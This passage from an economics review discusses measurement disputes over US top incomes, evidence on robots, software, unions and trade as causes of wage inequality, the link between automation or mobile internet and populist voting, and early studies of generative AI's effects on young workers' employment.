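Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024), in a comment also called *Income Inequality in the United States*, say they also found an outright error. In 2019, business partnerships deducted $589 billion from their taxable profits for the declining value of their assets. The national accounts put the true decline at $178 billion, so the other $411 billion was legally tax-exempt income. Auten and Splinter assigned most of this kind of income to sole owners, such as farmers and Uber drivers, instead of to partners. The top 1% receive 15%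 of sole owners' taxable income but 80% of partners'. Together with a similar problem for another type of company, this lowers the estimated top share by almost 2 points in 2019 and hardly at all in 1980. Correcting both problems would raise Auten and Splinter's estimate of the pre-tax increase from 4 points to about 6, the same as in the rival series.

Splinter had answered earlier criticisms in a reply included in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023). He agreed that the audit data imply that adding hidden income changes top shares little, but objected that the other team's method raises recent top shares by about 1.5 points. Auten and Splinter have since extended their series to 2022. According to the abstract in Unassuming Economist's *Income Inequality in the United States*, their updated methods had only modest effects on top shares.

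The two teams' estimates differ more after tax, partly because they treat public services differently. Piketty and his colleagues divide the cost of schools, roads and defence in proportion to income, which counts richer people as receiving more schooling. Auten and Splinter divide half of the cost equally among everyone, which accounts for 1.3 points of the gap between the estimates in 2014. Neither rule is obviously right for defence, but Gale and colleagues think education spending is closer to an equal amount per person.

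The after-tax dispute matters less here, because technology acts first on what people earn before tax. Even Auten and Splinter's uncorrected figures show the top 1%'s pre-tax share growing by two-fifths. But some of the rise in older estimates came from many business owners moving profits from corporate to personal tax returns after a 1986 tax reform, which made top incomes appear to jump. Piketty and Saez, in *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913–1998* (2003), accepted that such shifts matter in the short run but argued that most of the long-run trend was real.

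### From skilled workers to routine tasks

Economists first explained the growing pay gaps by arguing that computers made educated workers more valuable. On this account, graduates' pay advantage widened in the 1980s because demand for graduates outgrew the supply, as colleges were expanding more slowly than before.

People who used computers at work earned more, but employers were giving computers to people who were already well paid. In 1993 Alan Krueger reported that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10–15% more than similar people who didn't, which seemed to be direct evidence that computers raised pay. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke then found a similar advantage among German workers who used pencils or sat down at work. Pencils had presumably not made anyone more productive in the 1980s, so employers must have been giving them to well-paid people too.

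The skill account also can't explain why the real pay of less-educated men fell.

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace people in routine tasks, those that a programmer can break down into explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. Computers at the time could not manage staff or diagnose an unusual fault, but they made people who did such work more productive. They had little effect on cleaning or waiting at tables. Using official descriptions of occupations, the three economists found that routine work shrank most in the industries that adopted computers fastest. They estimated that their model explained about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

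Routine jobs were often in the middle of the pay scale, so this account predicts that employment will grow at the top and bottom and shrink in the middle. Employment roughly followed that pattern, but pay fit it less closely. Low-paid Americans fell further behind the middle in the 1980s, then kept pace with it in the 1990s. Computers are therefore a poor explanation for why the lowest-paid lost ground in the 1980s.

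### What the 50–70% estimate measures

The most cited estimate of technology's effect comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the US, then tested whether pay had grown more slowly in groups that had lost more of their tasks to machines.

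Nobody records how many tasks a group has lost, so they had to estimate it. For each industry they multiplied three numbers, then added up the results:

exposure = share of the group's pay earned in the industry × automation-driven fall in the industry's labour share × the group's concentration in routine jobs there

A concentration of 1 means the group is as likely as the industry's average worker to do routine work. Suppose automation has cut the labour share in carmaking by 20% and has not affected other industries. One group earns 40% of its pay in carmaking and has a concentration of 2, so its exposure is 0.4 × 20% × 2, or 16%. Another group also earns 40% of its pay there but works mostly in the design office and has a concentration of 0.5, so its exposure is 4%.

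Differences in exposure to automation accounted for 50–70% of the differences in pay growth between groups of workers from 1980 to 2016. Using a fuller model that allows for cheaper goods and for displaced workers moving into other jobs, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation cut the real pay of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8%, more than half of the actual fall.

In an interview in Robohub's *Study automation drives income inequality*, Acemoglu describes the estimate as a share of the change in inequality between groups, so it leaves out the gap between two workers of the same age, sex, race and schooling when one keeps a good factory job and the other loses it. If differences between groups made up half of the total growth in wage inequality, for example, automation's share of the total through this channel would be 25–35%. The estimate also reveals almost nothing about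 the top 1%, who are too few to affect the average pay of such large groups and who often live on profits.

Like comparisons between districts, a comparison of groups can't show what automation did to pay in general. The exposure measure also depends on attributing falls in an industry's labour share to machines, but the share can also fall because firms move work abroad or gain the power to charge more. Acemoglu and Restrepo used data on robots, specialised machinery and software to pick out the part due to automation, and found that allowing for firms' market power made little difference. They accept that their measure picks up some effect of moving work abroad.

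### Robots in America and Germany

Industrial robots allow a narrower but cleaner test, because an international federation counts them by industry and country. It counts only machines that need no operator and that factories can reprogramme for several tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, so a power loom would not qualify.

Nobody counts robots by town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, used each American area's mix of industries to estimate how many it had. The car industry uses 38% of robots, so an area with many carmakers was likely to get many. Car towns might also have been declining for other reasons, such as bad management at American firms. To reduce this problem, the researchers based their estimates on the growth of robots in the same industries in Europe, which American managers couldn't have influenced. Areas more exposed to robots had not been doing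 worse than others between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread quickly.

Between 1993 and 2007, American employers added about one robot per thousand workers. In an average area, this reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with an area that got no robots. Each robot eliminated about six jobs locally, including jobs in shops and building firms that lost customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to account for the gains to people elsewhere from cheaper goods and the robots' profits. They estimate that each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs nationally and that one more robot per thousand workers lowered national wages by 0.42%.

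These effects are real but small. At 3.3 jobs per robot, one robot per thousand workers removed about a third of 1% of jobs over fourteen years. Wages fell by 0.42% on average, and machine operators could have lost much more, but robots alone can't have doubled the college premium. Most of the 50–70% must come from software and other machinery, for which the evidence is less direct. *Robots and Jobs* found no negative effect on local jobs or wages from computers and other information technology. This fits the idea that computers often help people at work, but it also means that harm from software that replaces people is hard to detect locally.

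*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same method to 402 German districts and got a different result. Its figures appear below beside the local American ones.

| | US, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots added per thousand workers | About 1 | 4.6 |
| Local jobs lost or gained per robot | 6 lost | 0.3 gained |
| Change in average local pay for each extra robot per thousand workers | −0.77% | −0.04% |

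In Germany, each robot removed 1.7 manufacturing jobs but came with 2 extra jobs in other industries, mostly in firms that sell services to other businesses. By the stricter of Dauth and colleagues' two methods for calculating margins of error, both the losses and the gains could be zero. Some of the new service jobs may also be old factory jobs now counted in a different industry, since German manufacturers were outsourcing work such as cleaning and security in the same years.

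Dauth and colleagues used social security records to follow individual workers and see who bore the losses. Existing manufacturing workers became more likely to stay at their plant, often in a better-paid job with less routine work. Young people found fewer factory jobs, so they started in services instead, and more of them went to university. The pattern was almost the reverse among telephone operators, where the older women already in the job lost most.

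In Germany, average earnings hardly changed, but workers who stayed at their plant gained, while those who had to leave it lost a good deal and did not easily recover. Graduates and non-graduates fared about equally. Robots there mainly widened gaps between similar workers, a kind of inequality that the American 50–70% estimate leaves out. Automation could therefore have raised overall inequality more than that estimate implies, even if it raised the college premium less.

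Exports and worker protection help to explain why German workers did better. German carmakers export heavily, and the gains in service jobs came from districts with robots in car factories. German workers also had more protection. Where union membership was below the median, manufacturing employment fell about three times as much as elsewhere, and workers were half as likely to benefit from staying at the same plant. These estimates are imprecise, and districts with strong unions may differ in other ways.

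### Did machines lower the labour share?

Under the task model, automation should reduce the labour share within each industry that adopts it. *Robots and Jobs* supports this, reporting that the industries with the most robots had lower labour shares and employment but higher output per worker. For European manufacturing, *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms* (2019) suggests that robots shift income from wages to profits by helping a few very productive firms grow faster than their competitors. The fall in the labour share may therefore depend on which firms grow as well as on changes within each factory.

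Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) found that most of the recent decline in the labour share across the US economy took place within industries, and that shifts between industries contributed little. Goos and van't Klooster (2026), in *Latent changes in the labour share*, agree that the net effect of these shifts was small, but show that large shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. When technology makes one industry's products cheaper, consumers change how they divide their spending, and some of these changes favoured industries that pay out more of their income in wages, while others favoured industries that pay out less.

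For example, suppose half of all spending goes to factories with a labour share of 50% and half to services with a labour share of 70%, so the overall share is 60%. Automation then cuts the factories' share to 40%. If spending doesn't change, the overall share falls to 55%. If cheaper goods let people shift their spending until two-thirds goes to services, the overall share returns to 60%. Goos and van't Klooster conclude that technology need not keep lowering the labour share, though in the US such shifts in spending have not yet prevented a decline.

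The decline in the labour share may also be smaller than official figures show. In 2013, Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin calculated that about a third of it came from the way statisticians estimate the pay of the self-employed. The timing also makes the decline harder to attribute to technology, because the labour share fell mostly after 2000, while the college premium had been rising since about 1980. Computers may have caused both, but only if they first led employers to replace some workers with others and later to replace workers with capital.

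### Minimum wages, unions and imports

In 2002, David Card and John DiNardo argued that the timing of the rise in American wage inequality was evidence against technological explanations in general. Inequality rose fastest in the early 1980s, when few people had a computer at work. The share of workers using one grew from about a quarter in 1984 to about half in 1997, yet overall wage inequality changed little in the 1990s. Card and DiNardo also noted that the pay gap between men and women narrowed in the 1980s, which the spread of computers did not obviously explain.

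Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney replied in 2008 that the overall figure combined two trends. The gap between low and middle earners stopped growing in the late 1980s, but the gap between middle and high earners kept widening. This weakens Card and DiNardo's objection for the upper half of the pay scale, but their explanation, the minimum wage, is the better one for the lower half.

Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while inflation cut its value by about 30%. Low pay fell behind in those years but stopped falling behind soon afterwards, a pattern that matches changes in the minimum wage better than the spread of computers. But Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith compared states over three decades and found in 2016 that the minimum wage had a substantially smaller effect on inequality than earlier studies had claimed. They concluded that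 most of the increase in inequality in the lower half of the wage distribution had other causes. The minimum wage also can't explain why graduates' pay rose faster than pay in the middle.

The decline of unions could also affect the middle. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld (2011) estimated that it explained between a fifth and a third of the growth in American wage inequality from 1973 to 2007. During those years, union membership among men in private firms fell from 34% to 8%. Their upper figure assumes that unions also raise pay at nonunion firms, either because employers there want to keep unions out or because unions set a standard for fair pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that unions mattered little is compatible with this because it concerns only gaps between their 500 groups. Western and Rosenfeld also counted inequality among similar workers, which unions reduce by negotiating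 standard rates of pay.

Imports from China eliminated many American manufacturing jobs, but mostly too late to have started the rise in inequality. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American areas that made the same goods as China with areas that didn't, and attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. But most of the growth in imports came after 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization only in December 2001. By then the college premium had been rising for twenty years. Imports are also unlikely to explain the losses that economists attribute to robots, because the industries that installed the most robots were generally not the ones that faced the most Chinese competition.

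### Similar machines in different countries

Inequality has grown at different rates in rich countries that use similar machines, which suggests that technology alone did not determine it. In its 2018 report, the World Inequality Lab found that the top 1% received about 10% of pre-tax income in both the US and western Europe in 1980. By 2016, they received about 20% in the US and 12% in western Europe. Yet Europe had installed robots faster, adding 1.6 per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, compared with one in the US.

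The dispute over top incomes affects this comparison too. Auten and Splinter put the American top share at 14% in 2019, not far above the European one, which would leave much less for taxes and institutions to explain. But the European figures come from methods closer to those of Piketty and his colleagues, and Auten and Splinter's approach might change those figures as well.

French institutions seem to have protected the pay of less-skilled workers without the expected job losses, at least in the 1980s. In a 1999 study of the US, Canada and France, Card, Francis Kramarz and Thomas Lemieux found that the relative pay of less-skilled workers fell most in the US, less in Canada and not at all in France during that decade. A common argument is that technology hurt these workers everywhere, and that European rules turned the damage into unemployment instead of low pay. If that were correct,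 less-skilled French workers should have lost the most jobs relative to other workers, but the researchers found little sign of this.

Pay gaps also widened in West Germany, where the upper half of the pay scale was already spreading out in the 1980s and low pay began to fall behind in the early 1990s. Technology could well have caused the change in the upper half, since it happened at about the same time in West Germany and the United States. The lower half spread out at different times in the two countries, which points to national causes such as the American minimum wage.

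Taxes explain differences in top incomes between countries better than robots do. Piketty, Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva (2014) compared 18 rich countries since the 1960s and found that the top 1%'s pre-tax share of income rose most where governments had cut the top income tax rate most. Those countries did not grow noticeably faster, so the rich were probably not just working harder. But governments that cut top taxes often weakened unions and deregulated finance as well, and a comparison of 18 countries can't separate the effects of these policies.

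Comparisons between countries can't attribute a fixed percentage of the rise in inequality to technology, because its effects depend on institutions. Suppose that a machine cuts pay by 10% in towns without a union and has no effect in towns with one. In a town that has lost its union and gained the machine, either keeping the union or refusing the machine would have prevented the whole pay cut. A study of machines could therefore correctly attribute all of the cut to automation, and a study of unions could correctly attribute all of it to their decline.

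## Have automation and new media weakened governments in modern democracies?

Most people who lose work to robots today can vote, unlike the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830, so researchers have looked for their discontent in election results. New technology can also affect politics by changing what people learn about their governments. Both effects seem to have reduced the vote for mainstream or governing parties since the 1990s, but there is much less evidence that either has made states less able to govern.

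### Robots and the radical right

Radical-right parties in western Europe typically oppose immigration and European integration and promise to defend a national way of life. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not rely on voters' current jobs to measure who had lost out. A man who loses a factory job to a robot and becomes a cleaner now has a job that robots don't threaten, although he is exactly the kind of person the study is about. They therefore estimated what work each person would probably have done before robots spread:

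exposure = growth in the country's robots × expected automatability of the person's work

To get the second term, expected automatability, they took the probability that someone of the same age, sex, education and region would have worked in each occupation in the early 1990s. They multiplied each probability by a score for how easily machines could do that occupation, then added up the results. Suppose the only occupations are machine operation, which scores 0.9, and care work, which scores 0.2, and the number of robots has grown by 20%. Someone with an even chance of either job has an expected automatability of 0.55 and an exposure of 0.11 (0.55 × 0.2). Someone with only a 10% chance of operating machines has an exposure of about 0.05.

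The number of robots in a country can depend on things that also affect its elections. For example, firms buy more robots when the economy is doing well, which is also when voters may be happier with mainstream parties, and this would hide some of the robots' effect. To reduce this problem, Anelli and his colleagues used robot growth in other countries as an instrumental variable, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did in their study of American jobs. They used other countries because French politics, for instance, has little influence on how many robots Swedish firms buy.

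A person at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than a person at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. This is a large difference given that average support was about 5%, but its size depends on how automatability is scored. In *We Were the Robots*, the 2019 working paper behind the article, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation raised the probability of a radical-right vote by 2.8 points with scores based on experts' judgements, and by 1.3 points with scores based on workers' own views of new technology.

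A more serious problem is that age, sex and education affect how people vote for reasons unrelated to robots. Less-educated men might favour the radical right even in a country without robots. The instrument can't correct for this because it combines robot adoption abroad with the same personal characteristics. When the researchers allowed for occupational class and values, including views on tradition and gay rights, the estimate fell by about a quarter.

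The working paper's comparison of regions largely avoids this problem because it adjusts for each voter's age, sex and education and uses only differences in local industry. A standard increase in a region's robot growth raised the probability of a radical-right vote by 1.4 percentage points, and the estimate from official voting-district results was similar, at 1.8 points. This smaller effect is better supported, although industrial regions may have their own political traditions.

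People more exposed to automation were also less satisfied with their government and with how democracy worked in their country, and less confident that they could influence politics. These results are clear only when exposure is measured for individuals rather than regions. Anelli and colleagues think regional averages obscure them because winners and losers live in the same places. That is plausible, but the evidence on dissatisfaction still relies on the weaker of the two comparisons.

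### Did robots decide the 2016 American election?

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared 3,108 American counties to see whether Donald Trump gained more votes where industries had installed more robots. They measured the change in each county's Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016. In their preferred estimate, each extra robot per thousand workers added 1.3 points to that change.

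They then calculated what would have happened if robots had spread more slowly between 2011 and 2015:

votes Trump would have lost = 1.309% × reduction in robot growth × county's exposure × county's two-party votes

They gave these votes to Hillary Clinton and recalculated each state's result. The table shows Trump's lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where he would have lost.

| | Actual result | Robot growth 75% lower | Robot growth 95% lower |
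|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Trump's electoral votes (270 needed) | 306 | 280 | 260 |

The 1.3-point estimate implies that Clinton would have won the election with hardly any new robots, but only because Pennsylvania would have switched to her by about 0.01 points, or a few hundred votes out of six million. The estimate is not nearly precise enough to support that conclusion. A simple comparison of counties within the same state, without an instrumental variable, gives an effect of 0.5 points. With an effect of that size, only Michigan would have switched, and Trump would still have won.

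The instrument behind the larger figure is also imperfect. It combines each area's industries in 1980 with American robot growth, so it doesn't rule out the effects of troubles at American firms. Frey and his colleagues tried a second instrument based on European robots, but in the strictest version of the test it predicted American robots too weakly to be useful.

The counterfactual also assumes that slower automation would have changed nothing else, including the parties' choice of candidates, the campaigns those candidates ran, and the competitiveness of factories with fewer robots. It treats a difference between counties as the effect on the whole country, though the two may differ. Because the Democrats held the presidency in 2016, the result also doesn't show whether voters in these counties wanted Trump's policies or just wanted the governing party out.

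### Workers who gained, and workers who kept their jobs

Robots are concentrated in a few industries, while computers and software have changed work almost everywhere and helped many people who use them. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, 2022) followed about 61,000 British workers between 1997 and 2017. It tracked what happened to each person within the same industry as that industry invested more per worker in computers, software and communications equipment. This rules out the explanation that digital industries attract a particular kind of voter.

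Each additional £1,000 of digital equipment per worker raised graduates' pay by about 40p an hour and lowered the pay of people without qualifications by about 16p. Workers with more than a basic secondary education, about 61% of the sample in 2015, generally gained, while those with the lowest qualifications, about 20%, lost. Few people in either group became unemployed.

Graduates in these industries became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives, by less than one point each. Their support for whichever party was in government rose by about 1.5 points. Most of this shift came after 2010, when the Conservatives took office. Before then, these workers had reasons to support either party, because Labour was in power but the Conservatives' economic policies better suited people with rising incomes. Other kinds of investment had no such effects, so the results don't merely reflect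 working in a prosperous industry.

Digital technology therefore brought British governments some support as well as opposition. People without qualifications moved towards the UK Independence Party (UKIP), a right-wing populist party, but this estimate is very uncertain, and they made up only about 4% of the sample in the years with data on UKIP. The main results cover only people who stayed in work, so they probably understate the reaction of those who lost most.

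However, people may turn towards populists because they feel they are falling behind, rather than because they lose their jobs. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) used surveys that followed routine workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. About 25–30% of workers in rich countries still have routine jobs, which have declined mostly because employers don't replace workers who retire. Those who stay can feel they are falling behind even though their own pay and jobs are secure. Kurer found that this sense of relative decline increased support for right-wing populists, whereas unemployment and hardship did not.

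In a 2017 version of the study, Kurer reported that support for conservative and right-wing populist parties faded once people left routine work, whether for a better job or a worse one. If that pattern holds, the reaction could shrink as routine occupations do. The pattern would also help explain why Britain's early handloom weavers and modern office clerks reacted so differently. The weavers faced destitution, and their demands were mostly about pay. A clerk whose occupation is slowly disappearing may instead want to restore the standing the work once had.

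Other evidence points to status. *Who Is Left Behind?* distinguishes losing rank in the income distribution from becoming worse off financially, and links the loss of rank to radical-right voting. Equitable Growth's *Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies* (2025) describes a survey that asked people to compare their finances, political power and social status with those of 25 years earlier. Voters on the right more often felt they had lost political influence, while those on the left more often felt less respected. Technology is only one possible cause of such feelings. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (2025) argues that rising rents can also produce them, by forcing people out of the places where they have friends and a role.

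### Mobile internet and radio

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first to let people browse the web freely and share video on their phones. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In the average region, 39% of the population gained access over the decade. This expansion reduced the share of people with confidence in their national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from an average of 77%.

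Coverage reached different regions at different times, and confidence in government fell only after 3G arrived. The researchers also used lightning as an instrumental variable. Frequent strikes cause power surges that make networks expensive to maintain, so 3G spread more slowly in regions with more lightning. Older mobile networks, which carried mainly calls and texts, did not lower approval of government. 3G also did not reduce confidence in the local police, whose work people can judge for themselves. These results make it unlikely that a general increase in pessimism caused the decline.

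The content people found online mattered more than access itself. Approval fell only in countries that did not censor the internet, and it fell most where the government controlled newspapers and television but not the internet. 3G increased approval in the few least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, where people seem to have learned that their governments were better than they had thought. Elsewhere, corruption scandals changed public opinion more in regions with 3G coverage than in those without.

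Some of the fall in approval may therefore be justified, since voters need to know about corruption to punish it. But phones also spread false stories, as they did on WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election, and Guriev and his colleagues lacked the data to measure how much of the fall came from such stories.

In 33 European democracies, the average region's 3G coverage rose from 37% to 90% of the population. As a result, governing parties lost 4.7 points of the vote. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, but other opposition parties gained nothing. Better information about bad government doesn't explain this on its own, because any opposition party could have benefited from it. One reason may be that digital media let outsiders reach voters without relying on established institutions, as Jungherr and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Digital Media and the Surge of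 Political Outsiders*. The spread of 3G also reduced populists' vote when they were in government, so it didn't simply favour their ideas.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues, compares places with stronger and weaker radio signals and finds that radio's effect on the Nazi vote depended on who controlled the broadcasts. From 1929 the democratic government broadcast political news favourable to itself, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with access to radio. Hitler took over the broadcasts after becoming chancellor in January 1933, and by the election that March, radio was increasing the Nazi vote.

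Radio had first protected a democracy and then helped to destroy it. Its effect also depended on the listeners. Antisemitic broadcasts encouraged people to denounce Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been low. Radio was easy for a government to control because a few transmitters served the whole country. Mobile internet is harder to control because anyone with a phone can publish, although the results from countries with censorship suggest that a determined government can still protect its reputation.

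### How much of populist support does the economy explain?

In *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019), the political scientist Yotam Margalit argued that economists had exaggerated the role of economic insecurity, which he read the evidence as showing accounts for only a modest part of the populist vote. An economic change can decide a close election without explaining most of the winner's support. He added that voters' worries about immigration have little to do with their own finances, and that people who dislike social change may also become gloomier about the economy, so economic discontent would partly result from cultural discontent.

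The robot studies support his main point. The average American county in the 2016 study had 0.82 extra robots per thousand workers, which implies a gain of about 1.1 points for Trump, out of an average swing to the Republicans of 5.9 points. In western Europe, the average region added about 0.15 robots per thousand workers over two years. At the rate estimated from district results, this would add about 1.3 points to the radical right's vote, which averaged 5.7%. Even if these estimates are right and apply to whole countries, robots account for about a fifth of the Republican swing and about a fifth of the radical right's vote.

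These calculations count only robots installed in the few years before each election. They leave out software, imports and earlier automation, so the economy's total contribution could be much larger.

Economic and cultural causes are also hard to separate. In an interview for Dolan's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (2022), Piero Stanig said that his study did not present economic distress as the only or main explanation, and that treating economics and culture as alternatives was "unproductive". The published results on robots still hold after controlling for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and traditional values. Controlling for these attitudes may hide part of the effect if losing work makes people more hostile to immigrants. In an experiment cited in *We Were the Robots*, people chose to dismiss more immigrant workers when they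 read that layoffs were due to automation than when they read that layoffs were due to general restructuring.

Margalit's argument about gloomy voters is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how they feel about the economy. It is a weaker objection to the robot studies, because voters' moods don't determine how many robots factories buy. Overall, the evidence suggests that automation has increased populist support, but that most of that support has other causes.

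### Do welfare spending and unions soften the reaction?

The best evidence on welfare comes from cuts to it. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), the economist Thiemo Fetzer found that support for UKIP rose more among people and areas that lost more from the British government's welfare cuts after 2010. He concluded that without the cuts, Britain might have voted to stay in the European Union in 2016. Duane Swank and Hans-Georg Betz (2003) compared 16 European countries and found that foreign trade and investment were associated with more radical-right voting only where welfare systems were less generous. Neither study is about automation, and countries with generous welfare systems may also differ in other ways that affect the radical right.

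Kurer is more doubtful. If people turn to populists because their work has lost status, money for the unemployed may not win them back, particularly if they have never been unemployed. Both views could be right, since people may be angrier about losing a benefit they rely on than pleased about gaining a new one. Protecting job quality might address status more directly, but *Technology and precariousness*, published in Sociology Lens, reports that European labour-market institutions have done little to protect routine workers from worse jobs, especially in recessions.

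Unions could soften the reaction by limiting job losses and by influencing which party workers blame or support. Factory employment fell less in German districts with high union membership, and unions may have limited the losses there. Unions also used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties, but automation has shrunk the industries where unions were strongest. This might explain why voters exposed to robots moved right, even though people in threatened jobs say they want governments to do more to reduce inequality. Stanig suspects that union decline is part of the reason, but in 2022 his team was still collecting the data to test this.

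Governments may at least find it easier to fund compensation for automation than for competition from imports. Italo Colantone, another of the three researchers on the European study, points out that import competition led to the decline of entire industrial districts, while firms that buy robots tend to be successful and can be taxed. Voters would still have to elect a government that will provide compensation, and radical-right parties have often favoured low taxes.

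### A new government or a weaker state?

Most of these studies measure votes or approval. When unhappy voters remove a governing party, the state keeps its courts, tax offices and police for the new ministers to use. Elections can also prevent more dangerous strain, such as the barn burning by Swing rioters who wanted higher wages. An American worker with the same complaint in 2016 could vote against the party in power.

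A weakened state would struggle to collect taxes, enforce laws, pass budgets or transfer power peacefully. None of the studies of robots, digital work or mobile internet measured these things. The closest evidence is mixed. Lower satisfaction with democracy among people exposed to robots and the 2-point fall in turnout that accompanied 3G in Europe could be signs of weakness. But confidence in local police did not fall, and many British workers who gained from computers became more likely to vote and more supportive of the government.

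Automation and mobile internet could have weakened some states indirectly, by helping populists into office. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied populist leaders around the world since 1900 in *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023). They found that courts, elections and press freedom typically deteriorated under these leaders, and that after 15 years national income per person was about 10% lower than it would otherwise have been. But in most of western Europe between 1999 and 2015, the radical right won too few votes to govern alone, and what its leaders did when they reached office depended on far more than the technology that had helped them get there.

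## Do the early effects of AI resemble those of earlier technologies?

Four years after ChatGPT's release, the clearest sign that generative AI is affecting work is that American employers have hired fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to it. There has been no comparable change in employment or pay across the economy. Profits are at a record high, but they were climbing long before ChatGPT. Political opposition to AI is growing, though so far it comes more from fears about the future than from lost income.

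### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The main American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then tracks employment by age in each group.

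Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The main result compares these two changes:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Occupations exposed to AI employed 19% fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with other occupations, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same exposed occupations had no comparable gap.

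Employers hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but those already in such jobs did not become more likely to leave. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and less exposed jobs, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid occupations.

The decline in young people's employment was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mostly used AI as an aid. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues distinguished these uses with data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The overall pattern also held when they excluded technology firms and when they accounted for interest rates and remote work.

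Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed one, but only 9 points less after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Graduates may have struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

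The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and then fell back, so part of their decline came before ChatGPT. But by ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they had returned to their pre-boom position relative to other occupations, and they kept falling for more than three years afterwards.

The size of the effect may not apply to the whole country, because ADP's clients in the study were mostly larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 percentage points in the payroll records but only 2 points in a national survey, whose margin of error included zero. The two sources gave very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differed mainly in education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to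 have shown that AI caused the decline.

### Why did a Danish study find so little?

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and teaching. It linked their answers to official records and compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release.

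Chatbot users earned 4–9% more than non-users, but they had already done so before chatbots existed. After accounting for this earlier gap, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2%. Even people who said chatbots saved them over an hour a day saw no gain in pay. Computer users in the 1980s had also earned more than non-users before they started using computers.

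The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had also found minimal effects. The 2026 update looks more closely at how work changed. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and at workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but people often change occupation for better pay, so chatbots may explain little of the difference.

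The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. About 43% of workplaces did so. The largest effect consistent with the data would cut the share of young workers at those workplaces by a third of a percentage point, or 0.14 points across all workplaces. That is less than a quarter of the actual decline of about 0.6 points.

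The American study compares occupations, while the Danish one compares employers within an occupation. Suppose one software firm adopts AI and stops hiring beginners, and its rival stops hiring them too because it expects to adopt AI soon. Comparing the two firms would show no effect, although AI caused both decisions. Comparing software with nursing would show the decline in hiring, but it would show the same decline if software firms had stopped hiring because their customers had cut spending.

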